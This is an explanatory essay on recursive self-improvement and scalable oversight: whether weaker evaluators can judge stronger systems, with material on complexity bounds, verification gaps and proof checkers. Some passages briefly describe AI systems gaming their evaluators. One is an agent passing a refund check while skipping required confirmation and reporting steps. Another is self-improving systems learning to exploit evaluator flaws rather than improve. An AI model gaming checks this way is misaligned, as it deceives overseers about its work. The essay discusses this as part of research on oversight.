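# Can a simpler system judge a more complex one, and can machine intelligence bootstrap itself?

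## What does it mean for a simpler system to judge a more complex one?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve its own design, use the improved design to find further improvements, and continue until it far exceeded the people who built it. At every step, something has to distinguish the real improvements from the failed ones. An old objection is that a system able to recognise a more intelligent system would already have to be that intelligent, so a weak AI could never become a strong one by selecting improvements. The objection also applies to people, because AI systems now outperform their users at many tasks and the users still have to decide whether to accept the results. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

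### Mahoney's argument

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney stated the objection plainly on 15 June 2008 in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. He wrote that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart" (Mahoney, 2008). He gave no derivation, but one is easy to supply. Suppose a weak agent has a perfectly reliable test for higher intelligence. It can write programs at random, run the test on each and keep the first that passes. It has then produced a more intelligent agent using only what it had at the start, so any agent that can test for higher intelligence can also produce it.

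This derivation leaves out time. To find one particular 1,000-bit program by chance, the agent would have to try about 10^301 programs, and an agent that needs that long to find a better successor is hardly "that smart" already. The derivation also shows that a weak agent with the test could in principle select smarter and smarter successors, so Mahoney has to deny that a weak agent can have the test at all.

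Mahoney raised three more objections. The first was that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one whose shortest description is longer, though other members of the list disputed both the claim and its relevance. The second was that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200. The third was that he knew of no model of self-improvement, in people, animals, machines or software, that worked without an outside test of fitness. He asked for a simulation in which simple agents raise their own intelligence and work out for themselves what counts as progress. He did not count genetic algorithms, which make random changes and keep those that score well on a function the programmer chose.

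The point about IQ is weaker than it looks because it concerns only one scale. Psychologists calibrate IQ scores against a population, usually with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, about one person in 76 billion would score 200. That is roughly nine times the number of people alive, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on. People can still find out which of two very capable systems plays better chess.

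Mahoney also argued the other side. People improve themselves through school, practice and reading, although he thought this arguably did not count. Under Moore's law, computers would match the power of a human brain within a few decades, and making a machine more intelligent should be a straightforward hardware upgrade. Finally, about 10^7 bits of genetic information had produced brains that can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge, so he concluded that people are not too limited to understand their own code.

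### Ashby and problem solving as selection

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had taken nearly the opposite view half a century earlier. His 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* answered yes. He thought that problem solving is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. A chess player selects one of the legal moves, and a child naming an object selects one of the words it knows. If intelligence is the power to select well, then a machine that can select better than its builder is more intelligent in the sense that matters for the task.

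Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* uses chess to explain Ashby's idea. If a programmer writes down every good move, the computer can be no better than the programmer. But if the computer works through more alternatives than the programmer could, remembers which ones succeeded and decides faster, it will eventually overtake the programmer. Ashby's "intelligence amplifier" has two parts, one that produces possible courses of action and another that selects among them by a criterion from outside the machine. Information circulates between the two parts until a course of action meets the criterion.

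In modern terms, a generator is whatever proposes candidates, such as a random process, a mutation step or an AI model. An evaluator is whatever accepts, rejects or ranks them, such as a test, a proof checker, a judge model, a person or an environment. The generator doesn't need to be intelligent. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* quotes Ashby's remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers." If the generator is random, all the intelligence has to come from the evaluator and the time available to run it.

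Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* argues that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The amount needed depends on the number of possibilities, and the time depends on what sort of question the evaluator can answer. Ashby gives the example of searching for a single atom in the visible universe, which by his rough reckoning in the 1950s held about 10^73 atoms (the usual estimate today is nearer 10^80). On his figure, an evaluator that tests one atom at a time, a million a second, might need around 3 × 10^59 years. Making random proposals and giving each a yes-or-no test is this slow kind of search. An evaluator that can say which half of the remaining atoms contains the target needs 243 questions, which take just over four minutes at one a second.

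Ashby and Mahoney disagree less than they first seem to. The builder of a chess machine supplies the rules and the aim of checkmate, and a bad player can supply both. Mahoney worried that nobody can write down the equivalent of checkmate for intelligence in general. In September 2008, on another mailing list, he answered a correspondent's suggestion to measure a system by its output relative to the resources it uses. His counterexample was a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" for ever. It uses almost no resources and produces endless text, so by that measure it is highly intelligent. Mahoney argued that we cannot define which output is useful above our own level. We therefore have to fall back on tests by systems more complex than one brain, and the two he knew of were the economy and evolution.

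The paperclip program exploits the difference between ground truth and proxy. Ground truth is the real answer or performance that an evaluator tries to track, and a proxy is a measurable score that stands in for it. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating automatic checks for AI agents, gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent handling a refund must confirm with the customer before paying and report afterwards. These duties are in company policy but not in the task description, so a check that tests only whether the refund was paid will pass an agent that skipped both.

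### Four meanings of "simpler"

Mahoney's objections involve more than one sense of "simpler." In his point about Turing machines, a simpler system is one with a shorter description, and in his point about testing, it is one with less ability. A system can also be simpler because it is smaller or uses less computation, and having one of these four properties doesn't guarantee having the others.

A thermostat is simpler in the sense that it is smaller. It is little more than a temperature sensor and a switch, while the heating system it controls fills a building. Yet thousands of times a year it correctly determines whether the room is too cold, which the boiler cannot do. The thermostat can do this because measuring a room's temperature doesn't require knowing how the boiler works.

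The rules of chess are simpler in the sense that they take only a few pages to describe. Anyone who follows them can confirm that a move is legal or that a position is checkmate, even in a game between programs that would beat every human player. But working out what a short description implies can take an enormous amount of computation. The rules also determine whether perfect play ends in a win or a draw, yet no computer could find out by following every line of play. A short description can also specify a very large object. In the SL4 discussion that followed Mahoney's post, Thomas McCabe (2008) remarked that the algorithmic complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of that of a single PC.

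A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one, but the checker is not much shorter than a program that finds proofs. Adding a few lines of code that run the checker on every possible text in order produces a program that will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, although its running time is astronomical.

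A novice judging an expert is less capable but may not differ in the other respects, since their brains are about the same size and speed. Mahoney's argument depends on this sense of "simpler", which philosophers have discussed for a very long time. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. He concludes that only another doctor could, because the examiner would have to judge whether the man speaks truly and acts rightly in matters of health and disease, and nobody can do that without knowing medicine.

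Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can justifiably judge between rival experts while remaining novices. A scientist assessing another scientist can start from their own opinions on the subject, but a novice has none worth relying on and has to assess the source instead of the claim. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two witnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. He proposed five kinds of evidence: who argues better, whether other experts agree, how third parties who assess experts rate each one, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

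Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use this evidence well enough. A practised debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views with the right degree of independence, and it takes expertise in the field to know what that degree is. He thinks the criteria mostly help people extend their trust to new sources when they already trust the right ones. This is a serious difficulty for anyone judging by argument or reputation, but less so where results are visible. Someone ignorant of medicine can still count how many of each doctor's patients recover, a possibility Socrates passed over. That count may mislead, though, because the better doctor may get the sicker patients.

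Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch. If so, judging and producing answers are different abilities, and it does not follow in general that a system able to judge an answer could "already" produce it, as Mahoney's argument requires.

### Checking, ranking and certifying

How much the two abilities differ depends on what the evaluator has to do. In the easiest case, it checks one answer. In a follow-up post of 20 June 2008, Mahoney proposed building self-improvement on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One of his examples was factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, where checking an answer only requires multiplication.

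He then wrote that his own proposal has a difficulty, because there are no provably hard problems and choosing a set of hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them. The first claim is too strong, since mathematicians proved in the 1960s that some problems need enormous amounts of computation. Mahoney lacked such a proof for problems whose answers can be checked quickly. He stated the worry better in his September message. In the puzzle of finding numbers in a list that add up to zero, for example, a list containing both 5 and −5 is trivial, so the puzzle-setter must avoid such lists. Cleverer solvers will find subtler shortcuts, which the setter must also rule out, even though the contest rewards only solving. Factoring partly avoids this problem, because a setter can multiply two random primes to make a puzzle that they may be unable to solve themselves.

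A judge can rank two candidates without an absolute standard. Mahoney imagined an agent that makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser dying. The referee needs to know only the rules. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, until the agents solve chess and improvement stops. He thought contests over puzzles that the agents make up themselves would fail, because random changes make the average child worse than its parent and the contest measures intelligence too poorly to make up for that. His conclusion depends on the size of each effect, so a better test or more children per round could change it.

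Certifying a whole system means establishing how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. Mahoney noted that a modified copy of a chess player may not accept the rules when it is losing, and might kill its opponent after losing its queen. A record of won games does not rule this out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models agents as programs, the ground truth as a score that may be impossible to compute, and the evaluator as a procedure that must always stop and answer yes or no to a proposed update. It proves that, for programs in general, no such evaluator can approve every real improvement and reject everything else. Guarantees are possible when the evaluator runs a limited test on a limited number of candidates, but they cover only the score on that test.

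Mahoney's argument is therefore strongest for certification, and a reliable test of "a more intelligent agent" would amount to that. The argument fails outright for checking a factorisation or refereeing a game.

### Repeated improvement

A system bootstraps when it raises its own ability over repeated rounds without guidance from a more able system. Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which each round also makes the system better at improving itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities into improving models, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength.

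Mahoney's own definition was narrower than either. In a post quoted by Denis (2008), another member of the list, Mahoney required that the system use no outside information that was unavailable at the start, and that the agents know the goal and can test their own progress towards it. He excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. That makes his conclusion easier to defend but less interesting, because a weak AI that became strong by learning from experiments would not count. The definition of bootstrapping above allows a system to get information from the world, as long as it gets no guidance from anything more capable than itself.

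*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Hardly any let a system rewrite the criteria by which it improves. The survey also ranks evaluators by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and reports that stronger evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement.

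Repetition makes an evaluator's mistakes more serious. *Veritas* warns that a system that trains on whatever its evaluator accepts will get better at exploiting the evaluator's flaw, not at the task. This raises two separate questions: when people can rely on an evaluator that is weaker than the system it evaluates, and whether such an evaluator is good enough when every round starts from the winners it picked in the previous one.

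## Can a simple program produce something more complex than itself?

One of Mahoney's objections was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (the length of its shortest description). This is nearly true. A program that runs without random numbers or outside input can produce something more complex than itself, but only slightly. This limit prevents self-improvement only if a more capable system must have greater algorithmic complexity.

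### How much complexity a program can add

The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no description is much shorter than the full list. Switching to another programming language changes these figures by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

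Now consider a deterministic program, one whose present state always fixes its next state. Anyone who wants to reproduce its state after n steps needs only the program, its starting data and the number n. A short routine can run the program, count the steps and stop at the nth. This gives a bound that Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, apply to simulated evolution:

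K(state after n steps) ≤ K(program) + K(starting data) + K(n) + c

Here K is algorithmic complexity and c is the length of the counting routine, which is the same for every n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

Suppose a program and its data together take up 10,000 bits, and the program runs for 10^30 steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years to run it. Since log₂ 10^30 is about 99.7, the final state has a complexity of at most about 10,100 bits, leaving aside the constant and the end marker. Running the program for twice as long would raise this limit by one bit.

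Mahoney's claim is slightly wrong as he stated it. Replying in Mahoney's thread, Peter de Blanc described a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex. The first such descendant was built by a machine simpler than itself. But the model number gains digits slowly, so complexity still grows only logarithmically. Mahoney proved a similar result, that the nth program in a self-improving sequence has a complexity of at most the order of log n. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took this to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

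### Why the bound does not limit capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, had already disputed that inference in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He imagined a program that simulates 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth. The organisms compete over many generations, and the program prints the winner. The winner might be far more intricate and able than the first organisms, yet its algorithmic complexity is no greater than the program's, because the program completely specifies it. The bound on algorithmic complexity therefore doesn't rule out a simple program producing something far more capable than what it started with.

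He also gave the example of the universe. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a 500-bit program could generate all of history, including every civilisation and everything it learned. The whole universe would then have a complexity of about 500 bits. The Earth alone would have far more, because a description of it would also have to specify where in the universe to find it. By this measure, a person who wrote such a program would be much more complex than a galactic civilisation that arose inside it, even though the civilisation would be much better at mathematics.

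Greater complexity does not imply greater intelligence, and random noise is the simplest counterexample. Among files of a given length, the most complex are patternless. Adding a few million random bits to an AI system would make it more complex but not smarter.

The argument resurfaced years later on Twitter, where a user called Anton defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world. Anton argued that a more intelligent program must be more complex, because it captures more of the world's complexity. Since no program can output a more complex one, Anton concluded, no program can output a more intelligent one. A forum post, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, rejects the claim that a more intelligent program must be more complex. An ideal reasoner can have a short description, while a bad one can have an extremely long description because each of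 its mistakes takes bits to specify. One commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred observed positions and joins them with straight lines. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's initial position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and is shorter and more accurate.

Another commenter suggested that Anton meant only the shortest possible program for each level of accuracy. On that reading, the program for a higher level of accuracy can't be shorter than the program for a lower one, so the step is sound. But the first self-improving AI is very unlikely to be the shortest program that performs as well, so it could become more accurate without becoming more complex.

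Participants also objected that algorithmic complexity ignores running time. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The source code for a version that plays one practice game differs by only a few characters from the code for a version that plays 10^20, but only the first version is still a beginner when its practice ends. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero starts with no human games, yet its trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. By the measure of algorithmic complexity, that information was already in the rules, because a computer with unlimited time could regenerate it from them.

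Other measures do count running time. Aaronson (2011), in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, suggests using the length of the shortest program that produces the object quickly, which can grow much faster than log n. Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, is roughly the time that an object's shortest description takes to run. Random noise is shallow because its shortest description is a list that a computer can print quickly. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett explains that a slow process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, but a fast process can do so only by an unlikely accident. A closed program that improves itself does something similar to the slow process, since it adds the results of long computation to a short description.

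Long computation does not always produce anything worth learning. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change at once by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps under each of three equally short rules. Under rule 15 the models soon learned everything there was to learn, and under rule 30 they made no progress because the output looked like noise. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, which indicates a lot of learnable structure.

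### What a closed system cannot do

A program cannot work out the result of a coin toss it has not observed, and it cannot build a successor that could. More generally, processing data never increases the information it contains about the outside world. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that language models will not improve indefinitely by training on their own output. The paper accepts that this law only sets a ceiling. Its main objection is instead that a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's text has no standard by which any change would be an improvement. A proof checker or an experiment could serve as the missing evaluator.

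Complexity does limit what a program can learn to predict. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proves that a program able to learn every sequence of 0s and 1s up to a given complexity must be about as complex as the hardest of them. For any predictor, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so every predictor is always wrong on some sequence hardly more complex than itself.

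Combined with the earlier bound, this means a closed 10,000-bit program could not, in any feasible time, turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 20,000 bits. Anton's argument can establish no more than this, and it rules out little that anyone would want from an AI system. The sequence in the proof is constructed only to defeat one particular predictor. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 makes only finitely many mistakes on a sequence that begins with a billion random bits and continues with zeros for ever.

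Yudkowsky made a similar point about deciding which programs eventually stop. Anything that could do this for all programs up to a certain size would need to be about that size itself. But most ways of making a system more complex would not help it decide more cases.

### Random candidates

The bound applies only to deterministic programs. Reproducing the output of a program that tosses coins requires a record of the tosses. Finzi and colleagues give the standard counting argument that such a record is hard to compress. There are so few short programs that fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a description at least c bits shorter than the string. The chance that the record can be shortened by 30 bits or more is therefore less than one in a billion.

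An evaluator can check random bits without containing them. Suppose an engineer needs 1,000 codewords of 100 bits each to send messages over a noisy line. If every pair of codewords differs in at least 25 places, the receiver can identify the right one even after noise flips up to 12 of its bits. A short generator can fill the list with 100,000 coin tosses, and a short evaluator can check all 499,500 pairs. A random list will pass more than 95 per cent of the time. The accepted list almost certainly has a complexity of nearly 100,000 bits, far more than the generator and evaluator combined.

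The list does not need its complexity to be useful, however. The generator could have used pseudorandom numbers, which a short deterministic program calculates from a small starting value, and the resulting list would probably have passed too. Bennett makes the same point about the history of the Earth. If a deterministic rule had replaced every chance event with a pseudorandom one, living things would have very little algorithmic complexity but about as much logical depth as real ones. Random generation escapes the bound, but a simple program can produce a capable one without escaping it.

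Coin tosses also cannot supply every kind of information. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, considers ways of extending mathematics to settle questions that its present axioms leave open. He argues that the answers would require significant information about a specific mathematical sequence, which no process can create. Chance can produce a good list of codewords because a test can recognise one, but it cannot make up for the lack of a test.

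### Chaitin's theorem

Mathematical proof also has a complexity limit. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer can list every theorem. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, measured such systems by how many bits of axioms they assume. His best-known theorem is that a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity is much greater than the system's own. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below this limit, so for almost every string, it is true that its complexity exceeds the limit, but the system cannot prove it. The mathematician John Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the barrier "surprisingly low".

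The proof is by contradiction. If a formal system that a 10,000-bit program can describe could prove that some specific string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, then a program could go through the system's theorems in order until it found one like this, and print the string. That program would have to contain the system, the number 20,000 and a search routine, which together take little more than 10,000 bits. It would therefore print a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, which is impossible.

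In *Elegant Lisp Programs*, Chaitin applies the same reasoning to software. He calls a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output. Every task has at least one elegant program, but a formal system cannot prove that a program is elegant if the program is much larger than the system itself. An AI system that tried to make its own code as short as possible might succeed but be unable to prove it.

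If an evaluator accepted candidates only after proving that they were much more complex than itself, it would never accept any. The requirement would also be strange, because random noise would meet it best. The theorem does not prevent a simple evaluator from proving other facts about complex objects. *Incompressibility and Incompleteness*, a lecture by Craig DeLancey, gives the example of a simple theory that can determine whether a very complex number is odd or even. Similarly, the codeword evaluator can verify that every pair differs in enough places without knowing how complex the list is.

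Chaitin's theorem also allows evidence about how a candidate arose. Bennett notes that nobody can prove a particular long string is random in this sense, but mathematicians can prove that coin tossing produces such strings with high probability. Chaitin did not think these results ruled out machine intelligence either. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, he credits the computer scientists John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz with making him realise that Gödel's theorem, the best-known limit on formal proof, is "not an obstacle to a practical AI" system based on formal logic.

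### Von Neumann's critical size

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. Artificial machines seemed to make only simpler things, while living organisms had evolved into more complicated ones. He proposed that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others at least as complicated as themselves. He never defined "complication" exactly, but described it as "the potentiality to do things". His claim is therefore about capability and does not conflict with the bound on algorithmic complexity.

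*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. The machine has a constructor that can build any machine described on a tape, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller. The tape describes all three. The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and finally attaches the other copy to the new machine. The tape need not describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

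Von Neumann's machine can also build something larger than itself if its tape describes something larger. The tape can describe an extra part that isn't needed for reproduction. A random change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the description of the extra part can give them a new ability, which they pass on. This design allows a machine to produce more capable descendants, but it contains no evaluator. Instead, the environment determines which descendants survive.

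Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to language models. In their version, a system must be able to simulate itself, which they call introspection, rather than physically copy itself. They rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Their self-improving program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, modifies its code accordingly and outputs the modified program, which repeats the process.

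They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this ability, and they offer the threshold for language models as a hypothesis. Their proof is for an idealised, self-contained program. If such a program can direct changes to every part of itself, it must contain a description of its whole body and a means of interpreting that description. They note that this does not guarantee better performance, which also depends on how the program evaluates and modifies itself.

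They judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can often estimate whether it can answer a question, but the evidence that it has special access to its own workings is mixed. In one experiment they review, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour did, but in another, models had no such advantage. A language model also cannot read its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and they would not fit into the text it can process at once.

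The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that improvement requires a complete self-description. Evolution produced brains without any organism simulating itself. People now improve language models by training and testing them without being able to interpret their weights. An AI system could likewise train and test a successor without being able to interpret its own weights or the successor's. The formal model also assumes a working evaluation function, which Mahoney doubted a weak system could have.

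### The Munchausen obstacle

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that a system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel, for example, cannot understand how its own brain works. Becoming more intelligent might not help, because the system would also have more to understand. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

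Improving a system does not require understanding all of it, though that understanding would certainly help. Breeders produced faster horses long before anyone knew about genes. They needed only variation between horses, a way of passing it on and a race to compare the results. A program can similarly change one part of a copy of itself, run both versions on the same problems and keep the better one. Yampolskiy may be right that some improvements require a deeper understanding, but the squirrel example doesn't show that all of them do.

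He also argues that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. Any extra memory would become part of the system and need modelling too, and so on for ever. This would be a problem for a system that tried to track the contents of its whole memory at every moment. But a self-improving program mainly needs a description of its design, which does not get longer when someone adds blank memory. Von Neumann's tape avoids the regress, and so does the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber whose initial code includes a description of that code and of the hardware it runs on. A program often cannot predict its own behaviour any faster than by running, but it can still test a modified copy by running it.

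Yampolskiy also compares creating intelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, which would violate the conservation of energy. No known law conserves intelligence. The nearest equivalent is the bound on algorithmic complexity, and AlphaZero progressed from beginner to champion without violating it.

Finally, he attempts a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but modifies itself and then solves it. The modification was part of how the original program solved the problem, so that program could solve it after all. Like Mahoney's argument, this leaves out time. A program that cannot solve a problem within an hour might take a year to build a successor that can. The original program could then solve the problem in a year and an hour, which is consistent with the assumption that it could not solve it in an hour. The successor can also solve the next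 such problem in an hour.

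## When is it easier to check an answer than to find it?

Neither Mahoney's nor Yampolskiy's argument accounts for time, which is often the difference between checking an answer and finding it. An evaluator may recognise an answer within a minute but need longer than the age of the universe to find it unaided. Computational complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size. Researchers in that field have proved that checking takes less work than finding for some problems and strongly suspect it for many more, but for other problems checking is harder.

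### P, NP and certificates

One of Mahoney's puzzles was to find numbers in a list that add up to zero. In the list 14, −9, 23, −31, 6, 17, −8, one solution is 17, −9 and −8, which anyone can check with two additions. Finding a solution is harder because each extra number roughly doubles the number of combinations. A list of 100 numbers, each 30 digits long, has about 10^30 combinations. A well-known shortcut splits the list in half and compares sums from the two halves, which reduces the work to about 10^15 steps. But with 200 numbers, even the shortcut takes about 10^30 steps, while checking a solution takes at most twice as long as it does with 100.

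P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every correct "yes" has a certificate, which is extra information that lets a computer check the answer in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero, a bare "yes" is hard to check, but the numbers that add up to zero are a certificate. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate for "no" that is short for every list.

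Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. The zero-sum puzzle is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but on 3 December 2026 Konstantin Kakaes wrote in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column, that P versus NP "remains an open question". Even a proof that P and NP differ would guarantee only that some lists are hard, and Mahoney's puzzle-setter would still have to find them.

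In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that settles an algebraic counterpart of the question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers. If the table records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. Anthropic's paper proves that any general method for computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

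That makes the permanent hard to find, but it does not make it easy to check. Anyone can check one complete assignment of workers to jobs, but nobody knows of a short certificate for the claim that there are exactly 8,412,306 of them. (An evaluator who can question the solver over several rounds can do better, using what computer scientists call an interactive proof.)

### A proved gap

A matrix is a table of numbers, and checking the product of two large matrices takes fewer multiplications than calculating it by the schoolbook method. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim without calculating AB. The evaluator picks a random column r of n numbers,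 multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by r, and it accepts C if the two answers match. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n².

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50, and the evaluator picks r = (3, 7). Multiplying B by r gives (57, 77), and multiplying A by the result gives (211, 479). Multiplying C by r gives (211, 486), so the evaluator rejects C.

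A wrong C passes only if its errors cancel out. Once the evaluator has picked every number in r except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry, at most one value of the remaining number can make the errors in that row cancel. If the evaluator picks that number at random from a billion possibilities, the chance of accepting a wrong matrix is at most one in a billion. With only 0 and 1 to pick from, the chance could be as high as one half, and the evaluator would need 30 rounds for similar confidence. The guarantee holds even if an opponent designed the matrix to pass, as long as the opponent committed to it before the evaluator picked r.

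Until 2026, nobody had proved that finding the product of two matrices takes substantially more work than checking it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers expected the best possible method to need little more than n² operations, in which case checking would have saved almost no work. In October OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 operations (an exponent of 9/4), and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave an explicit version. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

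For matrices with a million rows and a million columns, ignoring constant factors, checking the product takes 10^12 operations and finding it takes about 3.2 × 10^13, or 32 times as many. A gap remains when constant factors are included. As Maier reports, OpenAI's preprint shows that finding the product always takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 1.6 × 10^13 here, while Freivalds' check takes 3 × 10^12 multiplications. An evaluator limited to 5 × 10^12 multiplications or divisions can therefore recognise an answer that it could not produce, which is impossible according to Mahoney's argument. The lower bound applies to methods that do arithmetic on the entries, so it does not rule out a faster method that works directly on their digits.

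This proved gap is modest and grows slowly. Ignoring constants again, it reaches a factor of 1,000 only for matrices with 10^12 rows. The gap is much wider in practice, because the n^2.25 method is only of theoretical interest. The schoolbook method takes 10^18 multiplications for the million-row matrices, about 330,000 times as many as the check.

### How a small program checks an enormous proof

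Freivalds' check works for only one kind of problem, but a proof checker works for almost any mathematical claim, provided that someone supplies a sufficiently detailed proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write such proofs. Its proof checker, called the kernel, is a few thousand lines long. If the kernel has accepted, for instance, that every prime above 2 is odd and that 104,729 is a prime above 2, it will accept that 104,729 is odd. It only has to substitute 104,729 into the general statement about primes and compare the result with the claim.

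The kernel can check a step without any information about why the author chose it or where the argument is going. Only finding the proof takes ingenuity, and the software that finds it can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty step. A longer proof takes more time to check but doesn't require a more sophisticated kernel.

In August 2026 this approach worked for Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Proving the theorem had been hard, and so had checking proposed proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians examined it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles repaired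 the gap in about a year with help from Richard Taylor, and published a 129-page proof in 1995.

Dozens of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took 11 days to write a version for Lean, about 13 million lines long and based on a later account of Wiles's argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. These checks saved effort, but the result's correctness did not depend on them, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that relied on an unproved statement.

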